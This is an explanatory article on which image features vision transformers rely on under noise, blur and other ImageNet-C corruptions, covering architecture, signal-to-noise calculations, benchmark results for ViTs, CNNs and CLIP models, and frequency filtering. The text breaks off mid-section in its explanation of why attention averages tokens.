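# Which image features vision transformers rely on under noise and other corruptions

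## Vision transformers, image corruptions and what it means to rely on a feature

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image model that splits a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through layers of attention. Attention updates each patch's vector using information from all the patches. ViTs are most often used for classification, which means assigning a photograph one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually train and test them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

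Photographs outside a benchmark are often of lower quality than those in it. Sensor noise, poor focus and heavy compression alter the edges and surface patterns that a ViT could use to classify an image, and it isn't obvious which of these features it needs to stay accurate. This is hard to determine partly for experimental reasons and partly because different experiments have taken "needs" to mean quite different things.

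### From pixels to a label

The transformer was originally designed for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. In the name of one of the paper's models, ViT-B/16, "B" stands for the "Base" size and "16" is the width of each patch in pixels.

ViT-B/16 cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 pixels wide and 16 high, and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The model multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to produce the patch's token, a vector that also has length 768. (The match is a coincidence of this model size; the "Large" version maps the same patch to 1,024 numbers.) Raw pixels enter the model only through this multiplication, so noise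 or blur has its first effect here. In *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) plotted the learned matrix of a ViT-B/16 as a set of small images and found them strikingly similar to the filters of a convolutional network.

Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so an image of a cat would get the same label if its patches were rearranged. To prevent this, the model adds to each token a learned vector for its position in the grid. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end of training, nearby positions have similar vectors, and so do positions in the same row or column. The model also places an extra token, called the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. It doesn't represent a patch, but collects the information needed to predict the label.

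The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a small network that processes every token separately, and each step adds its output to the token instead of replacing it. For the attention step the layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

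where $d$ is the length of the query, 64 in this model. The formula is a softmax: it turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Because the weights have a fixed total, a higher score for one patch takes weight from all the others. A token may put nearly everything on a few patches or spread its weight thinly, and attention entropy measures that spread. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, side by side in every layer. Some heads already reach across most of the image in the lowest layers, while others stay close to home.

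After the last layer, a linear step turns only the class token into 1,000 scores, and the highest score gives the label. Information about the cat from the patches can affect the label only if it has already reached the class token through attention.

A convolutional network (CNN) instead slides small learned filters across the image. Each unit in an early layer responds only to a small region, and units in later layers respond to progressively larger ones. This locality is built into the CNN's design, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training images.

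The name "ViT-B/16" specifies the patch size but not the image resolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained at 224 pixels, but by default they ran the last stage of training, fine-tuning, at 384 pixels with patches of the same size. The image is then split into 576 patches instead of 196, so each patch covers a smaller part of it.

### Corruptions and their severities

A corruption is a non-adversarial degradation of an image, applied at a stated severity. The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built from ImageNet's validation photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has fifteen corruptions in four families: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and "digital" (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and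 JPEG compression). Each corruption is applied at five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions.

For Gaussian noise, the program adds an independent random number to every colour value of every pixel, and a severity setting in the code controls how large those numbers tend to be. In the adapted version that ships with the software package yamle, the standard deviations for full-sized images are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). At the highest severity, the typical disturbance is more than a third of the whole range, and the program clips any values that fall outside the range. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, over a width that rises with severity from 1 to 6 pixels.

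Hendrycks and Dietterich put Gaussian blur in a small extra set meant for validation, not among the fifteen corruptions in the main benchmark, so an average "blur" score on the main benchmark covers other kinds of blur. They also stored the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image has a little compression damage too.

Level 3 of one corruption has no particular relation to level 3 of another; fog tends to hide an object more than a change of brightness does. To put the fifteen on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN:

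$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error averages the error over all fifteen corruptions, and lower is better. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reported 45.45% for a large ViT, against 58.27% for a large CNN with similar pre-training and 76.7% for ResNet-50, a standard smaller CNN. These figures are early evidence that ViTs perform rather well on corrupted images, but they don't show which features the ViT relied on.

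An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation for a particular model, searching for the small pixel change that hurts that model most, whereas noise is generated without reference to any model. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, a model's expected accuracy over a set of common degradations, from adversarial robustness, its accuracy under the worst perturbation within a small size limit. A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

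### The features in one photograph

Suppose the cat is a ginger tabby sitting in front of a pale wall. An *edge* is a sharp local change in brightness or colour, such as the line where the ginger ear meets the wall. *Texture* is a repeating or fine-grained surface pattern, such as the fur, which a viewer could recognise from a small square of the cat's side. *Local shape* is the contours and arrangement of an object's parts, such as the triangle of the ear or the curve of a paw. *Global shape* is the outline and layout of the whole animal, with the head above the body and the tail to one side. *Colour* is the ginger itself, however it is arranged.

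*Spatial frequency* is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. Unlike the other descriptions, it applies to every part of the picture. In a 224-pixel image, tabby stripes that repeat every 28 pixels would go through 8 cycles, and hairs that repeat every 4 pixels would go through 56. The broad difference in brightness between a darker cat and a lighter wall has a lower frequency than both.

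These categories overlap, however carefully they are defined. Fur consists of small edges, because each hair has a lit side and a shaded side. A tabby stripe is part of the texture because it repeats, but it also has a contour. The ear's outline is shape, but a crisp outline contains high frequencies, so a filter that removes fine detail softens the ear along with the fur. The overlap also occurs in images made specifically to separate shape from texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) contains examples from a well-known shape-against-texture test in which the supposed texture still carries contours of the object it came from.

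Experimenters get around this by using an operation in place of a definition. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffle them. They test for global shape with a 3 by 3 grid, because pieces about 75 pixels wide can still hold an entire ear, and for local shape with a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. These grids are reasonable choices, but the finer shuffle also destroys the overall layout, and the boundary between "local" and "global" depends on the grid size chosen. Burgert and colleagues themselves describe the features as continuous and interdependent.

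### Encoding, preference and reliance

The claim that a model "uses" texture can refer to at least three separate findings, which do not all agree for ResNet-50. *Encoding* means that information is present in the model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses it for its answer. *Cue preference* is which cue decides the answer when two cues in one image point to different classes. *Feature reliance* is how much correct recognition depends on a feature, which experimenters estimate by weakening that feature.

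In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested preference for shape or texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. Its next two answers were "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

A network that classifies a hybrid image by its texture can still encode the cat's shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes experiments that froze a trained ResNet-50 and trained a separate classifier on its internal activity. Using the output of the last convolutional block, this classifier correctly named the shape in such hybrid images 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In AlexNet, which also has a high texture bias, shape was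 easier to recover from the convolutional layers than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, likewise found that CNNs encode a good deal of shape, largely in their last few layers.

Tests of reliance give a different result again. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture of ordinary photographs with a filter that mostly spares strong edges, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept about 80% of its accuracy. When they shuffled the 6 by 6 grid, it kept 28%. On this evidence, losing local shapes hurts the network far more on ordinary photographs than smoothing textures does, even though it goes by texture when texture and outline conflict.

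The comparison is a little rough because the three groups tested different trained copies of ResNet-50, and "shape" in a hybrid image is closer to a full outline than to the parts that a fine shuffle destroys. But the measures do not have to agree. The result of a conflict test depends on how strongly each cue stands out in the image, and a classifier trained on the network's internal activity can pick up information that the final layers discard. Both points apply to ViTs as much as to CNNs.

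### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Reliance needs a number, and the usual one is *retained accuracy*: accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on the unaltered ones. Burgert and colleagues tested a ViT on 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. It labelled 92.9% of the originals correctly, and their published ratio implies about 59.1% after the 6 by 6 shuffle:

$$\frac{0.591}{0.929}\approx 0.636$$

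The ViT therefore retained about 64% of its accuracy. Dividing by the starting accuracy allows a comparison between models that started at different levels. It doesn't correct for lucky guesses, though, which matters when a task has few classes. Burgert and colleagues therefore rescale the results when comparing datasets, so that chance counts as zero. Their starting accuracies are also inflated, because they chose most of the photographs from those that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently.

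Interpreting the missing 36% is harder. A model might label the tabby correctly and then, after heavy blur, call it a fox. Perhaps the model needed the fur, and the blur removed it. Experimenters generally want to draw this conclusion.

But the blur may have destroyed much more than the fur. Burgert and colleagues measured this on 800 ImageNet photographs, using scores for surface detail (texture) and edge structure (shape) that equal 1 on the original image. A box blur 11 pixels wide lowered the texture score to 0.193, as intended, but it also lowered the shape score to 0.363. A model that relied on shape alone could easily fail on such images, and a careless reader would mistake that failure for reliance on texture.

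The altered image may also be unlike anything the model met in training, so that the model fails even though the useful information is still present. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new copies trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and most of the first model's drop must have come from its unfamiliarity with damaged images.

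Retraining the model on the altered images separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. But it produces a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and the new model may have learned to use cues that the old one ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores from their procedure, which is known as remove-and-retrain.

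How unfamiliar a corruption is to a model affects the results of nearly every experiment on corrupted images. ImageNet-C includes this effect on purpose, since Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on its corruptions. The same corruption can also be less familiar to one model than to another. Shuffling the squares of a grid creates straight seams in the image, and Burgert and colleagues point out that pre-training may have exposed some models to similar damage, for instance through Cutout, which blanks out squares of the training images. Two models can then differ in retained accuracy because of their training images, even if they rely on shape equally.

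A small drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a large one, but it can also be ambiguous. Hooker and colleagues showed on artificial data that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. If a ViT still recognises a tabby after its fur is smoothed away, it may never have used the fur, or it may have used both the fur and the ears and then relied on the ears alone.

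## How noise and blur alter edges and textures in an image patch

Noise and blur degrade the pixels of each patch before the model processes them. Noise adds random values to an edge or texture but leaves the underlying pattern in place, so how well the pattern survives depends mainly on its contrast. Blur reduces the pattern's contrast directly, and finer patterns lose more of it.

### An edge and a checkerboard under noise

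A greyscale patch of 16 × 16 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, might have an edge down the middle that leaves the left half 0.05 brighter than the patch's average and the right half 0.05 darker. Suppose noise then adds to each pixel an independent random number with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is severity 3 in yamle's version of the ImageNet-C code. The noise in a pixel is typically 3.6 times as large as the 0.05 difference, so a single pixel is a poor guide to where the edge is.

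The patch embedding doesn't work with single pixels, however. Every number in a token is a weighted sum of all the pixel values. The best weights for detecting this particular edge are +1/16 for each pixel on the left and −1/16 for each pixel on the right, and engineers call such a set of weights a matched filter. The edge adds 0.05/16 to the sum at every one of the 256 pixels, which makes 0.8 in total. The random numbers mostly cancel, and with weights of this size their sum has the same standard deviation as the noise in one pixel, 0.18. For a pattern of amplitude $a$ in a patch $N$ pixels wide, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

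$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{aN}{\sigma}=\frac{0.05\times 16}{0.18}\approx 4.4$$

A detector that reported an edge whenever the filter's output exceeded 0.4, halfway between its expected values with and without the edge, would be wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

If the edge is replaced with a checkerboard of single-pixel squares, alternately 0.05 brighter and 0.05 darker than average, the matched filter has the same weights in a chequered arrangement. The ratio is still 4.4 because the formula doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. This kind of noise is called white because it has equal power at every spatial frequency. It makes a fine surface pattern no harder to detect than an outline of the same contrast.

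Contrast makes a large difference. If the amplitude of either pattern is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ratio falls to 0.9 and the halfway detector is wrong about a third of the time, when pure guessing would be wrong half the time. The same calculation for all five severities gives:

| Severity | Noise (standard deviation) | SNR at amplitude 0.05 | SNR at amplitude 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
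| 2 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Severity 3 is also roughly where Gaussian noise began to visibly lower the accuracy of CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures to captions, in *SwordBench* (2026). The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object.

The calculation makes simplifications that affect the ratio in different directions. In a colour photograph, a grey pattern appears in the red, green and blue values alike, so a filter can combine 768 independently noisy values instead of 256, and the ratio rises from 4.4 to 7.7. But the learned matrix of a ViT has to serve every pattern in ImageNet and probably contains no exact match for this edge in this position. If the cosine between a filter's weights and the pattern is 0.5, for example, the ratio is halved.

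Clipping has little effect on a mid-grey patch, where about 0.5% of the noisy values fall outside the permitted range. On a pale wall of brightness 0.95, it changes about 39% of the pixels, nearly all at the bright end, and lowers the wall's average brightness to about 0.90.

Noise also adds detail. As a vector of 256 pixel values, the edge of amplitude 0.05 has length 0.8, while the noise has a typical length of 0.18 × 16, or about 2.9. Most of the noise lies in directions unrelated to the edge, so it has little effect on a filter matched to the edge. But the model's many other filters respond to it, so even a patch of blank wall produces a token with plenty of apparent fine structure.

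### Why fine texture usually disappears first

White noise obscures an edge and a texture equally if they have equal contrast, but in photographs they seldom do. As a rule of thumb, the amplitude of each frequency component in a natural image is inversely proportional to its spatial frequency. The tabby's stripes repeat every 28 pixels and its hairs every 4, so by this rule the hairs have about a seventh of the stripes' amplitude. If the stripes had a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.4 over some area of the coat, the hairs' ratio over the same area would be about 0.6.

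Noise tends to hide textures more than edges, but a high-contrast texture can remain visible when a faint edge does not. A zebra's stripes, for example, would still be visible in noise that hid the outline of a white cat against a pale wall. Noise also affects the components of a single edge unequally. A sharp step contains components of every frequency, and the finest are the weakest, so the broad change from bright to dark remains visible while the exact position of the boundary becomes uncertain. If a ViT loses accuracy under noise, it may have lost texture it needed, faint edges, or both.

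A model may still detect a texture that is too weak to detect in one patch, since fur covers many patches. Combining 25 of them, each with a ratio of 0.9, could in principle raise the ratio fivefold, back to 4.4. A ViT can combine patches through attention, which tends to act as a low-pass filter. But the fivefold gain requires the hairs to lie in the same position in every patch, which doesn't happen in real fur. The model would first have to recognise something fur-like in each patch separately, at a ratio where recognition is unreliable, so the true gain must be much smaller.

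The number of pixels on an object matters. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, warns that results on corrupted 32 × 32 pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones. This averaging may be part of the reason.

### The same patterns under blur

Gaussian blur contains no random numbers. If the width of the blur is $s$ pixels, it multiplies the amplitude of a wave-like pattern with $f$ cycles per pixel by

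$$\exp\left(-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2\right)$$

Both the width and the frequency enter as squares inside an exponential, so the transition from harmless to total is abrupt:

| Pattern repeats every | Amplitude left, blur of 1 pixel | Blur of 2 pixels | Blur of 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% | 6% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 93% | 50% |

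Blur affects the edge and the checkerboard differently, although they were equally detectable in noise. A blur of 2 pixels turns the single-pixel checkerboard into uniform grey. The same blur turns the edge's step into a ramp about 5 pixels wide, but the original difference in brightness remains intact a few pixels to either side, and the edge's matched filter still gives about 80% of its former output.

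Blur can nearly erase a fine pattern even when its contrast is high. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible amplitude is 0.5. If a pattern with that amplitude repeats every 4 pixels, a 2-pixel blur reduces the amplitude to about 0.0036, which is less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or 0.0039). At a more realistic starting amplitude of 0.05, the remainder is under a tenth of a step, and rounding erases it. Dividing by the same factor would undo the blur in exact arithmetic, but it can't recover a pattern that was rounded away when the image was stored.

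Noise and blur affect different features, though both usually remove a photograph's fine texture. Moderate noise hides a faint boundary between two large areas but leaves a fine, high-contrast weave visible, while moderate blur removes the weave and leaves the boundary visible. The other blurs in ImageNet-C use different formulas. Motion blur, for example, smears the image in only one direction, so stripes parallel to the movement survive.

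### Larger patches and smaller images

Under the noise formula, doubling the patch width doubles the ratio. A patch 32 pixels wide would raise the ratio of 4.4 to 8.9 and the ratio of 0.9 to 1.8, as long as the pattern fills the patch. If this held for whole models, ViTs with larger patches should be more robust to noise.

In the most extensive test, *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measured the ImageNet accuracy of all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of image models, with and without Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.2 and 0.44, from just above severity 3 to beyond severity 5. They ranked the models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy ones, and counted a model as robust if it ranked higher on the noisy ones. They also compared pairs of models that differed in only one design choice, to isolate its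 effect.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* found that models did better under Gaussian noise if they had a larger stem kernel (the stem is the first layer, which in a ViT is the patch embedding), a smaller input image, or average pooling instead of max pooling. ViTs trained on labelled images also did better than CLIP ViTs. The largest rise in rank was 506 places, and the largest gain in accuracy from changing a single factor was 21.6 percentage points. The experiments don't cover blur or weather, and the ICML 2026 version appropriately adds "Against Gaussian Noise" to the title.

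The theory behind the stem result is close to the calculation above. Kim and colleagues prove that if the stem is a low-pass filter, which mostly averages neighbouring pixels, the noise energy in its output is at most a constant divided by the square of the kernel's width. Widening the kernel from 16 to 32 pixels divides the energy by four, which halves the standard deviation. Simulations with plain averaging filters agreed closely with the prediction.

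The figure of 506 places is for a ViT-B/32, and the choice of measure matters a great deal here. The table gives Kim and colleagues' figures for five ViTs with the same training recipe and an input size of 224 pixels, along with the retained accuracy calculated from those figures.

| Model | Pre-training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Retained accuracy | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
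| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 79.15% | 62.21% | 78.6% | 375 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet only | 74.90% | 58.44% | 78.0% | 506 |
| ViT-B/8 | ImageNet-21k | 85.80% | 73.50% | 85.7% | 27 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 71.19% | 84.2% | 65 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21k | 80.71% | 65.31% | 80.9% | 327 |

The models with 32-pixel patches gained the most places in the ranking, yet they are the least accurate on noisy images and retain the smallest share of their accuracy. Whenever two models in the paper's tables differ only in patch size, the one with smaller patches is more accurate on noisy images. It usually also retains a larger share of its accuracy, with a couple of exceptions at higher resolution.

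Kim and colleagues defend the change in rank as a measure of how often a model overtakes others because its accuracy falls more slowly. But the ViT-B/32 with ImageNet-21k pre-training lost 15.4 points of accuracy, while the matching ViT-B/16 lost 13.3, and the ViT-B/32 still gained five times as many places. A model's starting position seems to explain much of this. The model that gained the most places began 1,075th out of 1,174, so it had many places to gain and few to lose. The paper recommends the ViT-B/32 as an example of a noise-resistant model, although the ViT-B/16 would label noisy photographs more accurately.

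The theorem doesn't carry over to ViTs because it concerns the noise in one token, and a ViT has many. Four 16-pixel patches cover the same pixels as one 32-pixel patch. If the model adds up the evidence from all four, the signal grows fourfold and the noise twofold, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles, just as it would in the larger patch. A larger patch averages earlier, but it gives the model no extra information about the image, and it reduces the number of tokens from 196 to 49. The theorem's assumption is also restrictive for a ViT, because a stem that only averaged would discard the checkerboard along with the noise.

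The evidence on kernel size is better for CNNs because Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five small collections (pets, aircraft, birds, cars and assorted objects), varying kernel size and resolution, and found that larger kernels raised accuracy on noisy images. A wider kernel in a ResNet can overlap its neighbours, so it doesn't have to reduce the number of positions, whereas a wider patch in a ViT does. This may explain the different outcome.

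The effect of input size on accuracy is more convincing, though uneven. An early ViT-B/16 reached 60.91% under noise at 224 pixels and only 54.91% at 384, even though the 384-pixel version was better on clean images. A very small ViT was almost ten points less accurate at 384 pixels than at 224. The gap shrank to 0.3 points for the ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21k pre-training from the table, and one medium-sized model did slightly better at the higher resolution. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage of small images to the averaging that occurs when a picture is shrunk, which leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel when going from 384 to 224 pixels. This applies when the noise is in the picture before it is shrunk, as in a photograph from a noisy sensor.

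Pooling matters mainly for the comparison with CNNs, since ViT-B/16 has no pooling in its stem. A pooling step replaces a small window of values with one number. The average of four equally bright but noisy values has a quarter of their noise variance and no bias. Their maximum is too high by about one standard deviation of the noise on average, because it selects the value the noise raised most. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in the stem of a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on noisy aircraft, but by less than a percentage point on birds.

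### CLIP and the scale of the input

A CLIP ViT has almost the same architecture as an ordinary ViT, so its lower ranking under noise needs another explanation. Kim and colleagues compared eight versions of ViT-B/16, all with final training on ImageNet. Under noise, the four with CLIP pre-training fell 74 to 158 places in the ranking, while the four with conventional supervised training rose. The groups' accuracies under noise overlapped, at 67% to 71% for the CLIP models and 61% to 75% for the others. But the CLIP models had high accuracy on clean images, and a supervised model that matched them there (85.1%) beat all four under noise, with 74.5%.

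The explanation that Kim and colleagues favour is a detail of preprocessing. Before an image enters the network, the program subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed constant. For the supervised ViTs the constant is 0.5, and for CLIP it lies between 0.26 and 0.28. Noise of 0.18 therefore reaches a supervised ViT as 0.36 and a CLIP model as up to 0.69. They express this as a bound on how far a perturbation $\eta$ of the image $x$ can move the output of the whole system $F$:

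$$\lVert F(x+\eta)-F(x)\rVert \le \frac{L}{c_{\min}}\,\lVert\eta\rVert$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three constants, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the network itself can magnify a change in its input. With the same $L$, CLIP's bound is 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times as high.

The bound alone explains little. Dividing by a smaller constant magnifies the edge in the patch exactly as much as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 4.4. A network trained on larger inputs can also learn smaller weights, which would make $L$ differ between the two models. Finally, an upper limit on the worst case may be a poor guide to the effect of typical noise.

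The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP ViTs on photographs of pets, once with CLIP's own constants and once with 0.5. For a model pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images, switching to 0.5 raised accuracy on noisy test images from 54.0% to 75.6%, the 21.6-point gain reported in the paper's abstract. For OpenAI's original CLIP, it raised accuracy from 70.2% to 77.3%. The choice of constants changed the accuracy of two supervised ViTs by only about a point, and with 0.5 they reached 89.2% and 92.6%, higher than any of the CLIP models.

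For the LAION model, using equal constants cut the gap to the weaker supervised ViT from about 35 points to 14. Pre-training is the obvious candidate for the rest. Kim and colleagues argue against it because transplanting blocks of weights from a supervised ViT into CLIP helped only a little. But the transplants often damaged the network badly (one cut its accuracy on clean pet images to 41%), so the small gain in accuracy under noise doesn't rule out the weights as a cause. Their test of the one architectural difference, an extra normalisation layer before the first attention layer in CLIP ViTs, is easier to interpret. They trained ViTs with and without this layer, and the version with it did better under noise.

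### ViTs and CNNs in the comparisons of 2021

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, they found that relative corruption robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets. This raised the question of whether a design without convolutions would differ, and in 2021 several groups tested the first ViTs.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) compared ViTs with ResNets after pre-training on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million images. They then fine-tuned all the models on ImageNet. With ImageNet pre-training alone, they judged the ViTs less robust on ImageNet-C than ResNets of comparable size, and making the ViTs bigger didn't help. Most of the ViTs improved with ImageNet-21k, and with JFT-300M the ViTs outperformed the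 ResNets on most corruptions. Smaller patches also helped once there was enough pre-training data, which is consistent with the accuracies in the later timm survey.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that models that were more accurate than others on clean images were generally more accurate on corrupted ones too. Some of their apparent resistance to corruption therefore comes from being better classifiers overall.

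Paul and Chen compared ViTs with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are enlarged ResNets, after pre-training both on ImageNet-21k. They concluded that the ViTs did better on every kind of corruption except reduced contrast. Their breakdown at severity 5 doesn't quite support this for noise:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Glass blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
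| BiT r50x1 (CNN) | 26 million | 80.0% | 26.25% | 21.70% | 12.44% | 25.94% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 83.97% | 23.27% | 31.65% | 28.80% | 43.36% |
| ViT-L/16 | 305 million | 85.15% | 39.10% | 36.71% | 36.30% | 49.69% |
| BiT r101x3 (CNN) | 388 million | 84.7% | 36.25% | 33.80% | 16.25% | 38.52% |

The ViT-B/16 comes last under Gaussian noise, behind a CNN with less than a third of its parameters. The same CNN also beats it on the other two kinds of noise, but the ViT-B/16 leads by 10 to 17 points on blur. An average over all corruptions does not show this reversal. The larger ViT does beat the larger CNN on noise, by 3 points at severity 5 and by about 9 when Paul and Chen average over the severities.

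Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so the ViT-B/16's results plausibly suggest that it can do without fine patterns but is easily misled by false ones. The comparison can't establish this, because the ViT and BiT models differ in more than attention. Paul and Chen point out that the ViTs were trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and the BiT models without it, and that the two families used different optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights).

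Differences in training can easily change a model's accuracy in noise by more than a few points. The timm survey contains several copies of ViT-B/16 with identical architecture and 224-pixel inputs, so any difference between them in noise must come from training. In Kim and colleagues' figures, one recipe gives 62.21% after pre-training on ImageNet alone and 71.19% after ImageNet-21k, a gain of 9 points from the data. With ImageNet-21k held fixed, the original 2020 recipe gives 60.91%, while the later one, which uses more regularisation and augmentation (random alterations of the training images), gives the same 71.19%. The two recipes therefore differ by 10 points in noise, although their models are less than 3 points apart on clean images.

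Some training recipes target noise directly. *Ditch the Denoiser* describes a method that trains a denoiser, pretrains a model first on the denoised images and then on the noisy ones, and then discards the denoiser. The tests include a ViT-B under noise with a standard deviation as large as the whole brightness range. The method is meant to build resistance to noise through the order of the training images, without changing the architecture. Neither of the 2021 comparisons trained a ViT and a CNN on the same images with the same recipe, which would be necessary to attribute an advantage in noise to attention itself.

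## Which spatial frequencies vision transformers use

A common explanation for the robustness of ViTs combines a theorem about attention with experiments on filtered photographs, although the two involve different kinds of frequency. According to this explanation, attention averages tokens, and averaging is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail. A ViT would therefore ignore texture and lose little when noise covers it.

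### Filtering a photograph

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a direction, a frequency in cycles per image, an amplitude, and a phase that sets the position of its crests. A colour channel of 224 × 224 pixels yields 50,176 coefficients, as many as it has pixels, and the inverse transform restores the image exactly.

To filter the image, a program transforms each colour channel, sets the unwanted coefficients to zero and applies the inverse transform:

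$$x_{\mathrm{low}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(m\odot\mathcal{F}(x)\right),\qquad m_{u,v}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max(|u|,|v|)\le S/2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are a wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros, and $S$ is the filter size. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) used this method for one of the main frequency studies of ViTs. Its printed formula has the smaller of $|u|$ and $|v|$ instead of the larger. This is presumably a misprint, because it would keep a cross-shaped region and let through fine stripes that are exactly vertical or horizontal.

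With $S=40$, the low-pass filter keeps waves of up to 20 cycles in each direction. In the earlier tabby example, it keeps the stripes (8 cycles) and the broad difference between cat and wall, removes the hairs (56 cycles) and softens the outline of the ear. The high-pass filter keeps what the low-pass filter removes. It leaves the hairs, and thin lines where the ear and the stripes had sharp borders, but blanks out the smooth areas.

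Those thin lines appear because a sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies. In a row of 224 pixels with a bright left half and a dark right half, about 98% of the pattern's energy lies at 20 cycles or below. The other 2% makes the boundary crisp, and a high-pass filter turns it into a narrow light-and-dark line along the edge. A high-pass photograph therefore looks rather like a line drawing with fine texture added. Shape and texture can each appear at both high and low frequencies, since outlines survive the high-pass filter and the tabby's stripes, which are a texture, survive the low-pass filter.

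Unlike Gaussian blur, an abrupt frequency cut-off also leaves faint ripples beside strong edges. A model may lose accuracy on filtered images partly because its training images had no such ripples.

### Why attention averages

Because the softmax weights are positive and add up to one, each token receives a weighted average of the value vectors, and an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

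Suppose four tokens in a row each hold a single number, and each token gives a weight of 0.4 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 shrinks to 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, while the constant pattern 1, 1, 1, 1 does not change.

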